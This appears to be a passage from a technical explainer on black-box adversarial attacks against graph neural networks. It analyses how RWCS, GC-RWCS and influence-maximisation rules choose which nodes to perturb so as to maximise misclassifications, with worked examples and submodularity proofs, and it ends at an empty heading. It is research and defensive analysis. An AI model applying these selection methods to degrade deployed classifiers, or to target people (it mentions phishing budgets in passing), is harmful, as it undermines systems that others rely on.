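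Attention is the most serious exception. Because a GAT's coefficients depend on learned parameters, the attacker cannot work out the mixing matrix from the edges. Xu and colleagues note that influence then resembles a biased random walk, but the attacker doesn't know the bias, which can overturn the ranking. Suppose that in the 12-node graph each $x$ gives 80% of its weight to itself and 10% to each of $a_1$ and $a_2$, while all other nodes still average equally. With $L = 1$, the score of each $a$ drops from 2.14 to 0.74, while each $x$ rises from 0.62 to 1.09, so the two best-connected nodes become the worst choices. Altering a node's features also changes the attention weights, an effect that the random-walk formula leaves out. A corrected version of RWCS still did well against GATs in tests, which suggests that their attention weights were much closer to equal than the weights in this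 example.

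## Why can an attack raise a model's loss without causing many new errors?

When Ma and colleagues attacked a GCN on Citeseer, RWCS raised the loss almost in proportion to the perturbation strength $\lambda$, the amount by which the attacker shifts each feature it changes. Over the same range, accuracy fell at first but soon levelled off. PageRank gave nearly the same loss and accuracy curves. Accuracy levelled off similarly when they strengthened the attack by changing more features per node (they normally changed 2% of them, or 74 on Citeseer).

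GC-RWCS, the corrected version of RWCS, raised the loss least of all the rules tested but lowered accuracy the most at higher strengths. With $\lambda = 1$ and the 10% cap, RWCS lowered the GCN's accuracy on Citeseer from 75.1% to 69.9%, and GC-RWCS lowered it to 65.1%.

RWCS can even do worse than picking permitted nodes at random. In a test on Cora with the 30% cap, random selection cut the accuracy of JKNetConcat, the JK-Net that concatenates its layers' outputs, from 86.2% to 70.7%, but RWCS cut it only to 79.3%. (A second table in the paper gives 79.7% for the same test.) Against a GAT, random selection cut accuracy from 87.8% to 73.9%, and RWCS cut it to 82.5%. Ma and colleagues ran new experiments in 2021 and found that RWCS did worse than random selection in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset under the 30% cap, and tied in the ninth.

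An uninformative ranking would do about as well as random selection, so the RWCS scores must lead the attacker to worse-than-average sets of nodes, at least under a strict cap.

### What a loss counts

Define the shortfall of node $j$ as

$$s_j = \max_{k \neq y_j} H_{jk} - H_{jy_j}$$

The shortfall $s_j$ is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of node $j$'s true class. The model misclassifies node $j$ when $s_j$ is positive, so the attacker wants to turn as many negative shortfalls as possible positive. The size of a positive shortfall affects the loss but not the accuracy.

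With two classes, the cross-entropy loss of a node is $\log(1 + e^{s_j})$. Suppose a node starts at $s_j = -2$ and the attack raises its shortfall by 4 for each unit of $\lambda$. Its loss is 0.13 at $\lambda = 0$, 2.13 at $\lambda = 1$, 6.00 at $\lambda = 2$ and 10.00 at $\lambda = 3$. The node becomes an error just after $\lambda = 0.5$ and still counts as only one error as its loss keeps growing by about 4 per unit. If an attack reaches a fixed group of such nodes, their total loss keeps rising in a nearly straight line after the number of errors stops growing.

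Losses also differ in which nodes they respond to. The table shows how fast each loss grows as the shortfall grows, for two classes:

| Loss | Formula | Slope where the model is right | Slope where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss printed in the 2020 paper | $\max(s_j, 0)$ | 0 | 1 |
| Plain margin | $s_j$ | 1 | 1 |
| Carlini-Wagner, usual form | $\min(s_j, 0)$ | 1 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy | $\log(1 + e^{s_j})$ | Below 0.5, near 0 if confident | Above 0.5, near 1 if confident |
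| Tanh margin | $\tanh(s_j)$ | Highest near $s_j = 0$ | Highest near $s_j = 0$ |

The first row is the loss used in Proposition 1. As the previous section showed, the gain that the proposition predicts comes entirely from nodes the model already misclassified.

This follows from the formula but doesn't by itself explain the experiment, in which Ma and colleagues plotted cross-entropy. Cross-entropy responds to correctly classified nodes, but only weakly. Its slope is 0.05 when the model gives the true class a probability of 0.95, and 0.95 when the model gives it only 0.05. The same push therefore adds 19 times as much loss at the badly misclassified node as at the confidently correct one.

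Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, studied this problem for attackers who change edges and can see the whole model. They often found that cross-entropy rose on large graphs while accuracy stayed the same. In some runs, accuracy fell during the first rounds of optimisation and then recovered almost to its original level while the loss kept rising. When they changed 1% of the edges to attack a one-layer GCN on Pubmed, an attack on cross-entropy used much of its budget on nodes that were already misclassified. An attack on the tanh margin avoided most of this waste. In a greedy attack on the same dataset, counting cross-entropy only for correctly classified nodes roughly doubled the fall in accuracy.

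Attacks published since then have also used losses that favour nodes close to changing class. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) sets each logit's sign by the true label and passes the result through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that is flat at both ends, so confidently right and confidently wrong predictions contribute little to the gradient. Such a loss requires the model's logits and the true labels, which a strict black-box attacker doesn't have.

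Geisler and colleagues considered the 2020 result largely unrelated to their own. Their main reason was that the gradient of the loss determines how the budget is allocated in their attacks but not in RWCS, where the attacker ranks nodes by column sums and cannot tell which predictions are wrong. They also described the 2020 loss as the plain margin, which doesn't match the printed formula, but their main reason holds for either loss.

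A better loss wouldn't change the RWCS ranking either. The proof of Proposition 1 requires only that the expected slope be the same at every node, and an attacker who knows nothing about individual nodes could assume this for any loss in the table. Replacing one loss with another therefore changes the constant $C$ but not the order of the nodes. The choice of loss helps explain why a large predicted gain need not mean many errors, but it doesn't explain the poor results compared with random selection.

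### Influence that goes to waste

RWCS calculates the value of an attack set by summing its members' scores. This is reasonable for a loss that keeps growing but wrong for errors, because once an attack has changed a node's class, further influence on that node can raise the loss without adding another error.

The 12-node graph from the previous section shows the effect. There, $a_1$ and $a_2$ both have edges to all of $x_1$ to $x_6$, and $b$ has edges to $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$. Assume one layer, a model that starts with every node right, and a simple rule for errors: a node flips to the wrong class when the altered nodes make up more than 0.3 of its average. (Real thresholds vary from node to node.)

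An attacker using RWCS to choose two nodes of any degree picks $a_1$ and $a_2$, whose scores total 4.29. Each $x$ then receives an influence of 0.67, more than twice what it needs, and six nodes flip. The set $\{a_1, b\}$ has a lower total, 3.89, but flips nine. Altering $a_1$ alone already gives each $x$ an influence of 0.33, so adding $a_2$ flips no more nodes, while adding $b$ flips the three $y$ nodes. If loss grew in proportion to total influence, $\{a_1, a_2\}$ would still raise it more. Ma and colleagues saw this pattern on Citeseer.

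The better choice depends on the strength of the perturbation. Under the linear theory, doubling $\lambda$ halves the influence needed to flip a node, so a stronger attack means a lower threshold:

| Threshold | Nodes flipped by $\{a_1, a_2\}$ | Nodes flipped by $\{a_1, b\}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.30 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.20 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.14 | 8 | 11 |

With a weak perturbation, an $x$ node flips only if both $a_1$ and $a_2$ change, so concentrating the attack is the right choice. The 2021 experiments are consistent with this. When $\lambda$ was very small, RWCS sometimes did better (against GCNs, for example) than one of the rules Ma and colleagues had designed to replace it.

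The same graph shows how RWCS can do worse than random selection. With a degree limit of $m = 3$, the attacker can alter only $x$ and $y$ nodes. If it can alter two of them, RWCS picks two $y$ nodes, which score 0.75 each, compared with 0.62 for each $x$. At a threshold of 0.3, this pair flips three nodes (the two altered nodes and $b$), while a random pair flips 2.1 on average. At a threshold of 0.14, the RWCS pair still flips three nodes, but a random pair flips 4.4 on average, and no permitted pair flips fewer than the RWCS pair.

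The reversal has two causes. The first is that both $y$ nodes influence $b$, so their effects overlap. The second, which would arise even with a single altered node, is that the column sum includes influence beyond what is needed to flip a node. Altering $y_1$ puts an influence of 0.50 on $y_1$ itself and 0.25 on $b$, far more than is needed to flip either at this threshold. Altering $x_1$ spreads a smaller total over three nodes, with 0.33 on $x_1$ and 0.143 on each of $a_1$ and $a_2$, which is just enough to flip all three.

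A strict degree cap probably makes this worse on real graphs. Among nodes of similar degree, RWCS favours those whose nearby nodes have few neighbours. These tend to lie on the periphery of the network, where their influence stays concentrated on a small group. A random node is more likely to lie in the well-connected part, where a deep model spreads its influence thinly over many nodes. If the perturbation is strong enough that a little influence can change a prediction, the random node causes more misclassifications.

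The tests fit this account, though none isolates it. In the 2020 tests on Cora with the 30% cap, random selection lowered the GCN's accuracy by only 3.0 points, and RWCS did about equally well. Random selection lowered JKNetConcat's accuracy by 15.5 points, which suggests that single nodes did much more damage there, and RWCS did much worse than random selection. In 2021 Ma and colleagues raised $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 and changed how they built $\epsilon$. Random selection then lowered the GCN's accuracy by 6.6 points, while RWCS, which had roughly tied with it before, lowered it by only 4.9. Because both settings changed, the greater strength may not be the only cause of the difference from 2020.

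A small artificial graph with four communities provides evidence for overlap. Ma and colleagues drew each rule's choices on it in 2021, and the rules that had done best on the real datasets spread their nodes more evenly over the communities. Geisler and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for the plateau on Citeseer. When the number of altered nodes is fixed and the perturbation is severe, the attack may already have flipped every node it can reach, so a larger perturbation would flip no more.

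The plateau should be somewhat below that limit. All the altered nodes receive the same $\epsilon$, so in the linear approximation the attack pushes the logits of every node it reaches in the same direction. As $\lambda$ grows, the model assigns all of these nodes to a single class, and its prediction is correct for the nodes that belong to that class.

### Vulnerable sets

Ma and colleagues described the saturation formally by asking, for each node, which attack sets make the model wrong about it. Let $g_j(S)$ be 1 if the model misclassifies node $j$ when the attacker alters the nodes in $S$, and 0 otherwise. The misclassification rate is then

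$$h(S) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} g_j(S)$$

Ma and colleagues call the collection of attack sets with $g_j(S) = 1$ the vulnerable set of node $j$. They assume that altering more nodes never repairs an error, so any set that contains a successful attack set is also successful. (An attack that pushes many nodes towards one class will break this assumption at some nodes by moving them into their true class.) Under this assumption, the smallest successful sets, those that contain no smaller successful set, determine all the others. Ma and colleagues call these smallest sets the basic vulnerable set of node $j$ and prove that each node has exactly one.

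In the 12-node graph with a threshold of 0.3, the basic vulnerable sets are:

- for $x_1$, the single nodes $a_1$, $a_2$ and $x_1$, each with an influence of 0.33
- for $y_1$, the single nodes $b$ and $y_1$, each with an influence of 0.50
- for $b$, any two of $b$, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, since each contributes 0.25
- for $a_1$, any three of $a_1$ and $x_1$ to $x_6$, since each contributes 0.14.

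A stronger perturbation makes these sets smaller. At a threshold of 0.14, one altered node is enough in every case.

Once every basic vulnerable set contains only single nodes, choosing an attack set becomes a coverage problem. Each node $i$ covers the list of nodes that it can flip on its own, and the number of new errors is the number of nodes that appear on at least one chosen list. Coverage has diminishing returns, or in technical terms it is submodular. For any sets $S \subseteq T$ and any node $v$ outside $T$,

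$$h(S \cup \{v\}) - h(S) \ge h(T \cup \{v\}) - h(T)$$

For example, adding $a_2$ to an empty set at a threshold of 0.3 flips six nodes, while adding it to $\{a_1\}$ flips none.

The inequality can fail when some nodes need several altered neighbours. At the same threshold, adding $y_2$ to an empty set flips only $y_2$, but adding it to $\{y_1\}$ also flips $b$, because $y_1$ has already brought $b$ close to changing.

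Real models will contain nodes of both kinds, so Ma and colleagues give an approximate result. Let $\tilde{h}(S)$ be the share of nodes that the model misclassifies without an attack or that at least one member of $S$ can flip alone. This is a coverage function, so it is submodular. It never exceeds $h(S)$, and the difference is the share of nodes that flip only when several members of $S$ act together.

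Ma and colleagues' Proposition 2 rests on two further assumptions. The first, which they call homophily, is that if an attack set $S$ of at least two nodes makes the model wrong about some node, it makes the model wrong about $b(S) \ge 1$ nodes. As written, this is true by definition. They take a large $b(S)$ as a sign that similar nodes cluster together, but the proof doesn't require $b(S)$ to be large.

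The second assumption, "considerable perturbation", is what produces the result. Of those $b(S)$ nodes, at least a share $p$ must be ones that a single member of $S$ would suffice to get wrong, with

$$p > \frac{r}{r+1}$$

It follows that $\tilde{h}(S) \ge p \, h(S)$. Dividing by $p$ gives

$$\tilde{h}(S) \le h(S) \le \frac{\tilde{h}(S)}{p} < \left(1 + \frac{1}{r}\right) \tilde{h}(S)$$

The misclassification rate is then within a factor of $1 \pm \gamma$ of a submodular function, for some $\gamma$ below $1/r$.

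### How demanding the assumption is

The lower bound on $p$ rises as the attacker gets more nodes. $p$ must exceed $27/28$ (0.964) with the 27 nodes allowed on Cora, and $197/198$ (0.995) with the 197 allowed on Pubmed.

If an attack on Cora leaves 40% of the nodes misclassified, or about 1,083, at most 38 of them can depend on two or more altered nodes acting together. On Pubmed, the same error rate means about 7,887 misclassified nodes, of which at most 39 can depend on joint action. The limit is nearly the same, even though Pubmed is about seven times larger, because $r$ is 1% of the nodes on both graphs.

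The condition must also hold for every successful attack set of two or more nodes, including badly chosen ones. It fails in the 12-node graph with $r = 2$ and a threshold of 0.3, where $p$ would have to exceed $2/3$. The set $\{y_1, y_2\}$ flips three nodes, and single members account for exactly two of them. A set of three $x$ nodes flips those three and also $a_1$ and $a_2$, so single members account for only $3/5$. On a real graph, an attacker could alter several neighbours of one node and flip nodes that no single one of those neighbours could flip alone.

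Ma and colleagues don't report a measured value of $p$ in either paper. The assumption becomes more plausible as $\lambda$ grows, but the plateau on Citeseer doesn't show that it holds there. An attack can run out of reachable nodes even if many of them needed two altered neighbours to flip.

If the assumption holds, a greedy method, which repeatedly adds the node with the largest immediate gain, is guaranteed to achieve a constant fraction of the best possible value. That fraction is at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, for an exactly submodular function that never decreases as the set grows. For the approximate case, Ma and colleagues rely on a theorem that Horel and Singer first published in 2016. The theorem, as given in *Maximization of Approximately Submodular Functions* (2024), is that greedy selection still achieves a constant fraction of the optimum if the relative error is at most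 one divided by the number of items chosen. The paper also shows that greedy selection can lose this guarantee if the error shrinks any more slowly than that as the number of items grows. The condition in Proposition 2 is therefore roughly the weakest under which the theorem still holds.

The fraction can be much lower than 63%. *Maximizing approximately k-submodular functions* (2021) gives it as $1 - 1/e - O(\delta)$ when the relative error is $\delta / r$. This is close to 63% when $\delta$ is small, but Proposition 2 allows any $\delta$ below 1, and the guarantee is weak when $\delta$ is near 1.

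The guarantee also applies to $h$, which includes the errors the model made before the attack. An unattacked GCN misclassified 14.4% of nodes on Cora. If the best possible attack raised this to 22%, about what the strongest rules achieved with the 10% cap in 2020, altering no nodes would already give 65% of the maximum.

A more basic difficulty is that greedy selection needs the value of $h$ for each candidate, which a strict black-box attacker can't calculate. Ma and colleagues use Proposition 2 to motivate a greedy rule, but the proposition does not guarantee how much damage their rule, which uses a substitute for $h$, will do to a real model.

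### The greedy correction

GC-RWCS, short for Greedily Corrected RWCS, uses the transition matrix to guess which nodes each candidate could flip alone. It then picks candidates one at a time. The inputs are the node limit $r$, the degree limit $m$, the walk length $L$ and two whole numbers, $l$ and $k$. The procedure is:

1. Calculate $M^L$. In each row, replace the $l$ largest non-zero entries with 1 and all other entries with 0. (If a row has fewer than $l$ non-zero entries, they all become 1.) Call the result $Q$.
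2. List the candidates, which are all nodes with $d_i \le m$. Start with an empty attack set $S$.
3. Add up each candidate's column in $Q$. Put the candidate $z$ with the highest total into $S$.
4. Remove $z$ from the candidates, along with every node within $k$ edges of it.
5. Find every row of $Q$ that has a 1 in column $z$, and set that whole row to zero.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until $S$ contains $r$ nodes.

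Row $j$ of $Q$ marks the $l$ nodes with the most influence on node $j$. The procedure treats each of them as able to flip node $j$ alone, so a candidate's column total is the number of nodes it could flip. Step 5 clears row $j$ once an altered node covers node $j$, so node $j$ no longer adds to any candidate's total. This addresses both kinds of waste, because a node counts at most once however many altered nodes influence it, and an influence of 0.50 counts no more than one of 0.14 if both are among the row's top $l$.

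Take the 12-node graph with $L = 1$, $l = 7$, $k = 1$, two nodes to alter and no effective degree limit. No row has more than seven non-zero entries, so $Q$ has a 1 for every member of each neighbourhood, and the first column totals equal the degrees:

| Candidate | Total before the first pick | Total after picking $a_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 7 | Picked |
| $a_2$ | 7 | 1 |
| $b$ | 4 | 4 |
| each $x$ | 3 | Excluded |
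| each $y$ | 2 | 2 |

The attacker picks $a_1$, which ties with $a_2$. Column $a_1$ has a 1 in the rows of $a_1$ and $x_1$ to $x_6$, so the attacker sets those seven rows to zero. The total of $a_2$ drops from 7 to 1 because only its own row still adds to it. The total of $b$ is still 4, so $b$ becomes the second pick. GC-RWCS picks $\{a_1, b\}$, while RWCS would have picked $\{a_1, a_2\}$.

The two picks, $a_1$ and $b$, cover 11 rows but flip only nine nodes at a threshold of 0.3. The two covered nodes that don't flip are the picks themselves, because each makes up too little of its own average to change class. They still count as covered because $Q$ records only whether an influence is among the top seven, not how large it is. At a threshold of 0.14, all 11 covered nodes flip.

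Step 4 excludes nodes near those already picked, because Ma and colleagues reason that nearby nodes tend to influence similar targets. Clearing rows already removes most of this overlap, but the exclusion also spreads out the choices when $Q$ is wrong about which nodes influence which. According to the 2021 paper, the exclusion contributes to the results of GC-RWCS.

The exclusion can reduce coverage, though. If $a_1$ and $b$ shared an edge, picking $a_1$ would bar $b$, which could still cover the three $y$ nodes. (Here $l$ would have to be 8 to keep every neighbour of $a_1$.) The best candidate left would cover only one. Without step 4, the procedure is ordinary greedy selection for a coverage problem, which is guaranteed to cover at least 63% as many rows of $Q$ as any permitted set could. Step 4 removes this guarantee because the method may have to reject the candidate with the largest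 gain.

Ma and colleagues used $L = 4$, $l = 30$ and $k = 1$ for every model and dataset. Because each row of $M^L$ adds up to 1, the 30th largest entry in a row can't exceed $1/30$, or about 0.033. GC-RWCS still treats the node with that entry as able to flip the target on its own. This may be nearly true for a strong perturbation, but it greatly overstates the node's effect for a weak one. In that case, the attacker should use a smaller $l$ or allow influences to add up.

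## How does influence maximisation choose a set of nodes?

GC-RWCS assumes that a candidate can flip a node if its influence on that node is among the $l$ strongest. In 2021, Ma and colleagues instead asked how much total influence it takes to flip a node. Their answer turns the choice of an attack set into a form of influence maximisation, which computer scientists had already studied for marketing.

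### The marketing problem

A company wants to give free samples of a product to a few people, who may persuade their friends to buy it, who may persuade others. Influence maximisation asks which people to start with. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2003), in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*, gave the first efficient methods with proven guarantees for it. One of their models, the linear threshold model, works as follows:

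1. Each person $v$ gives every neighbour $w$ a weight $b_{vw} \ge 0$, and these weights add up to at most 1.
2. Each person has a threshold $\theta_v$, drawn at random between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.
3. The company activates a set of $k$ people, called seeds.
4. In each round, a person becomes active if the weights of their active neighbours total at least $\theta_v$. Active people stay active.
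5. The process ends when a round activates nobody new.

The company wants to choose the $k$ seeds that together lead to the largest expected number of active people at the end. The thresholds are random because the company doesn't know how easily each person is persuaded.

Kempe and colleagues tested several ways of choosing seeds on a network of 10,748 physicists linked by joint papers. In the linear threshold model, greedy selection reached about 18% more people than choosing the people with the most links. In another model, each newly active person had one chance to activate each neighbour, with a probability of 10% per joint paper. In this model, choosing people at random did better than choosing by number of links once there were more than 12 seeds. The best-connected physicists were clustered together, so the first seed reached most of the people the others could reach. RWCS can do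 worse than random selection for a similar reason.

### How much influence flips a node?

Write the total influence of an attack set $S$ on node $j$ as

$$t_j(S) = \sum_{i \in S} [M^L]_{ji}$$

This is the chance that an $L$-step random walk from $j$ ends at an altered node, so it can't exceed 1. If each ReLU is replaced by its average effect, the model becomes linear, and altering $S$ changes the logits of node $j$ to

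$$H_{jk}(S) = H_{jk} + t_j(S) \, \eta_k, \qquad \eta = \rho \, W^{(L)} \cdots W^{(1)} \epsilon$$

The number $\eta_k$ is how far the perturbation moves the logit of class $k$ per unit of influence. It is the same for every node because all altered nodes receive the same $\epsilon$.

The model misclassifies node $j$ if some wrong class $k$ ends up with a larger logit than the true class $y_j$. Rearranging gives

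$$t_j(S) \, (\eta_k - \eta_{y_j}) > H_{jy_j} - H_{jk}$$

The right-hand side is the margin by which the true class originally beat class $k$. The bracket on the left is the rate at which the perturbation closes that margin. Dividing the margin by this rate gives the influence needed for class $k$ to overtake the true class.

In Proposition 1, Ma and colleagues state that node $j$ is misclassified when $t_j(S)$ exceeds a threshold $\theta_j$. Their printed formula for $\theta_j$ uses whichever incorrect class has the largest logit after the attack. That class can change with $S$, so the formula doesn't define a fixed threshold.

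Suppose a node has logits of 3 for its true class, 2 for class B and 1 for class C. Each unit of influence raises B by 1 and C by 10 and leaves the true class unchanged. B needs an influence of $1/1 = 1$ to overtake the true class, while C needs only $2/10 = 0.2$. Below an influence of about 0.11, B is the leading wrong class and the printed formula gives a threshold of 1. Above it, C leads and the formula gives 0.2. Each threshold correctly predicts whether the node is misclassified for the sets it applies to, but influence maximisation needs a single threshold that doesn't depend on $S$.

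For a node that the model first classifies correctly, the repair is simple. Take the smallest of the required influences over the wrong classes that $\epsilon$ favours over the true one:

$$\theta_j = \min_{k \,:\, \eta_k > \eta_{y_j}} \frac{H_{jy_j} - H_{jk}}{\eta_k - \eta_{y_j}}$$

In the example, $\theta_j$ is 0.2 whatever the attacker alters. Classes that $\epsilon$ does not favour over the true class can be left out because their scores start below the true class's score and stay there. If $\epsilon$ favours the true class over all others, no class qualifies and the threshold is infinite. The attacker also can't cause a node with a threshold of 1 or more to be misclassified, since the total influence can't exceed 1.

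The repair doesn't work for nodes that the model misclassifies before the attack. If $\epsilon$ pushes such a node towards its true class, a small influence may leave it misclassified and a larger one may correct it. On Cora, this affects at most about 14% of nodes for a GCN, since the unattacked model classifies the rest correctly.

Because the derivation averages the ReLUs, as the one for RWCS does, the threshold is exact only for the linearised model.

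With fixed thresholds, the attacker's problem is to maximise the number of nodes for which $t_j(S) > \theta_j$, subject to the limits on $|S|$ and degree. It matches the linear threshold model in most respects but not all:

| | Linear threshold model | Attack on a GNN |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen nodes | Seeds | Altered nodes |
| Weight of $i$ on $j$ | $b_{ji}$ | $[M^L]_{ji}$ |
| Result | Node becomes active | Model misclassifies node |
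| Spread | Repeated rounds | One round |
| Chosen nodes count as reached | Always | Only if their own thresholds are exceeded |

The attack has only one round because a wrong prediction does not change the features of neighbouring nodes. Influence still travels across several edges, but $M^L$ already accounts for that.

### Unknown thresholds and a difficult search

A strict black-box attacker can calculate $t_j(S)$ but not the threshold $\theta_j$, which depends on the model's logits, its weights and the true class. The search would be hard even if the attacker knew every threshold. Ma and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently.

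The problem is hard even when $L = 1$ and every threshold is so low that a single altered neighbour flips a node. In this case, $r$ altered nodes flip the whole graph if and only if every node is in the neighbourhood of at least one of them. Deciding whether such a set of $r$ nodes exists is the dominating set problem, which is a standard example of NP-hardness.

Greedy selection has a guarantee in that case because each node needs only one altered neighbour. It can lose the guarantee when several altered nodes must act together. In the 12-node graph, let $L = 1$ and let every node have a threshold of 0.4. Altering only $a_1$ or only $a_2$ gives each $x$ an influence of 0.33, which flips none of them, but altering both flips all six. Adding $a_2$ therefore gains no errors when the set is empty but six when it already contains $a_1$, which violates submodularity.

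A greedy attacker who picks the node that adds the most errors at each step would start with $b$, because it flips the three $y$ nodes. The attacker would then add a $y$ node, which flips $b$, for a total of four errors. The best pair, $\{a_1, a_2\}$, flips six nodes. If the graph had 60 $x$ nodes instead of six, all joined to both $a_1$ and $a_2$, the best pair would flip 60 and the greedy attacker would still flip only four.

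Kempe and colleagues proved that fixed thresholds can make influence maximisation hard even to approximate. In their construction, a very large group of people becomes active only if everyone in a smaller group does, so missing one person in the smaller group loses nearly all of the spread. The argument needs two rounds of spread and doesn't carry over directly to the attack, but the problem can also be hard with one round. If every target needs two particular nodes altered, the attacker must find $r$ nodes that include as many of these pairs as possible. This is the densest $k$-subgraph problem, and no efficient method is known to always get within a constant factor of the best answer.

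### Treating the thresholds as random

Ma and colleagues deal with both obstacles by treating each threshold as a random number. Let $F(t)$ be the probability that a node's threshold is below $t$. The expected number of errors is then

$$E(S) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} F(t_j(S))$$

The attacker can calculate this exactly once it has chosen $F$. The thresholds don't have to be independent, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

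Under their Proposition 2, $E$ is submodular if $F$ is concave for all non-negative values, meaning that its curve never gets steeper as $t$ grows. If $S \subseteq T$ are two attack sets and $i$ is a node outside $T$, adding $i$ to either set raises the influence on node $j$ by the same amount, $[M^L]_{ji}$. But $t_j(T)$ is at least as large as $t_j(S)$, so the increase for $T$ starts at least as far along the curve, where $F$ is no steeper. The gain in the probability of an error is therefore no larger for $T$ than for $S$. Summing over all $j$ preserves this inequality.

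*Submodularity of Influence in Social Networks* (Mossel and Roch, 2009) proves a theorem that covers repeated rounds of spread and more general ways of combining neighbours' influence. The result above is close to a special case of it. The paper also shows that the corresponding condition is necessary. If each node's chance of activation lacks diminishing returns, one can build a network in which the expected total lacks them too. So if $F$ gets steeper anywhere above zero, submodularity can fail for some choice of influences.

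With a fixed threshold of 0.4, $F$ is 0 up to 0.4 and then jumps to 1, so it isn't concave. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.4, $F$ rises in a straight line and then stays level, which is concave. Altering $a_1$ alone then gives each $x$ an 83% chance of flipping, and adding $a_2$ raises that chance by only 17 percentage points.

### InfMax-Unif and InfMax-Norm

Ma and colleagues turn this into two selection rules, which differ only in the distribution they assume. InfMax-Unif assumes that every threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a number $a$. The expected number of errors is

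$$E_{\text{Unif}}(S) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \min\left(\frac{t_j(S)}{a}, \, 1\right)$$

Each node adds to the total in proportion to the influence on it until that influence reaches a cap, $a$. Further influence on the node adds nothing.

InfMax-Norm assumes a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The cumulative curve of a normal distribution is concave only above its mean, so the mean can't be positive if the objective is to be submodular. With a mean of zero, the objective is

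$$E_{\text{Norm}}(S) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \Phi\left(\frac{t_j(S)}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. Extra influence on a node loses value gradually instead of stopping at a cap. Taken literally, a mean of zero implies that half of all nodes are misclassified before the attack, which is far from true of a GCN on Cora. But this only adds a constant to the objective. Replacing every negative threshold with the positive one of equal size would lead to the same choices.

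Both rules use the same greedy procedure:

1. Calculate $M^L$, list the nodes with $d_i \le m$ and set the influence on every node to zero.
2. For each candidate $i$, add up how much $E$ would rise if column $i$ of $M^L$ were added to the current influences.
3. Put the candidate with the largest rise into $S$ and update the influences.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until $S$ has $r$ nodes.

For Cora, $M^L$ has at most 7.3 million entries, so choosing 27 nodes takes at most about 200 million small updates, which an ordinary laptop can handle. Kempe and colleagues had to estimate the value of each candidate set by simulating the spread 10,000 times. The attacker doesn't need these simulations because its problem has only one round.

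GC-RWCS, the rule Ma and colleagues proposed in 2020, closely resembles InfMax-Unif with a low cap, since both give no credit for influencing a node that already counts as flipped. The main difference is that InfMax-Unif adds small influences together, while GC-RWCS counts each influence as either enough to flip a node on its own or zero.

### What the cap changes

If $a$ is at least 1, the cap has no effect, because the total influence on a node never exceeds 1. The objective is then the sum of the column sums divided by $a$, so InfMax-Unif chooses the same nodes as RWCS. Ma and colleagues make this point for an infinite $a$, but $a = 1$ is enough. Thresholds in the standard linear threshold model also go up to 1, so with only one round of spread, that model would reduce to RWCS.

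With a lower cap of $a = 0.3$ in the 12-node graph, $a_1$ has an influence of 0.33 on each $x$, which the cap reduces to 0.3, and 0.14 on itself. Its capped influences sum to 1.94, compared with 1.15 for $b$, 0.59 for an $x$ and 0.55 for a $y$. The greedy attacker picks $a_1$, which ties with $a_2$. After that, $a_2$ would add only its influence on itself, 0.14, because the $x$ nodes have reached the cap. Node $b$ would still add its full 1.15, so the attacker picks it second.

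The table gives the expected number of errors for the two most important pairs, with thresholds equally likely to lie anywhere up to $a$:

| Cap $a$ | $\{a_1, a_2\}$ | $\{a_1, b\}$ | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7.0 | 10.3 | $\{a_1, b\}$ |
| 0.5 | 6.6 | 7.8 | $\{a_1, b\}$ |
| 0.7 | 6.1 | 5.6 | $\{a_1, a_2\}$ |

The choice changes at a cap of about 0.60. Above that, enough of $a_2$'s influence on the $x$ nodes still counts for $a_2$ to beat $b$, and the result is the same as for RWCS. A strong perturbation lowers every threshold, so a low cap suits it.

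The degree limit can reduce the number of nodes the attacker flips more than a poor choice of cap does. Suppose every threshold is exactly 0.3 and the limit is $m = 6$, which excludes $a_1$ and $a_2$. The best permitted pair flips four nodes, compared with nine without the limit. InfMax-Unif with $a = 0.3$ finds such a pair, consisting of $b$ and one of the $x$ nodes. No selection rule could do better, because the limit excludes the nodes that influence all six $x$ nodes at once.

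Even with a cap of 0.3, the best set can depend on how the nodes' thresholds are distributed up to that cap. If the degree limit is lowered to $m = 3$, only $x$ and $y$ nodes are available, and InfMax-Unif with $a = 0.3$ picks two $x$ nodes. When thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 0.3, this pair causes 3.9 errors on average, compared with 3.0 for the two $y$ nodes that RWCS would pick. When every threshold is exactly 0.3, the two $x$ nodes flip only themselves, while the two $y$ nodes flip three nodes. The $x$ nodes give $a_1$ and $a_2$ an influence of 0.286 each, just below the threshold. InfMax-Unif still counts each of these as nearly a full error, because most thresholds in its assumed distribution are below 0.286.

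### What the guarantee covers

The $1 - 1/e$ (63%) guarantee for greedy selection, which Kempe and colleagues also used, applies to InfMax-Unif for any $a$. For InfMax-Norm, the guarantee is more informative when applied to the increase over $E_{\text{Norm}}(\emptyset)$, because this excludes errors that the attack did not cause.

The guarantee is relative to the best set that obeys the same limits on number and degree. In the example with $m = 6$, it would apply to the most errors a permitted pair can cause, not the nine errors possible without the limit. Mossel and Roch note that improving on 63% is NP-hard for influence maximisation in general.

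The 63% guarantee applies to expected errors under the distribution of thresholds that the attacker assumed. If the real model's thresholds follow a different distribution, or if influence spreads differently from a random walk, greedy selection may have optimised the wrong quantity. The attack is therefore not guaranteed to cause 63% of the errors that the best permitted set could cause in the actual GNN.

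Some other changes to the problem leave the guarantee largely intact. Kempe and colleagues show that the objective stays submodular when nodes have different weights. An attacker who knows roughly which part of a graph covers which subject could therefore give no weight to a region that $\epsilon$ pushes towards its true class, where thresholds are infinite. Kempe and colleagues also extend their method to marketing that only raises a person's chance of becoming a seed, provided that further spending on the same person has diminishing returns. An attacker could use this to divide a budget between phishing attempts that may fail, and the guarantee can still come arbitrarily close to 63%.

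### What real thresholds look like

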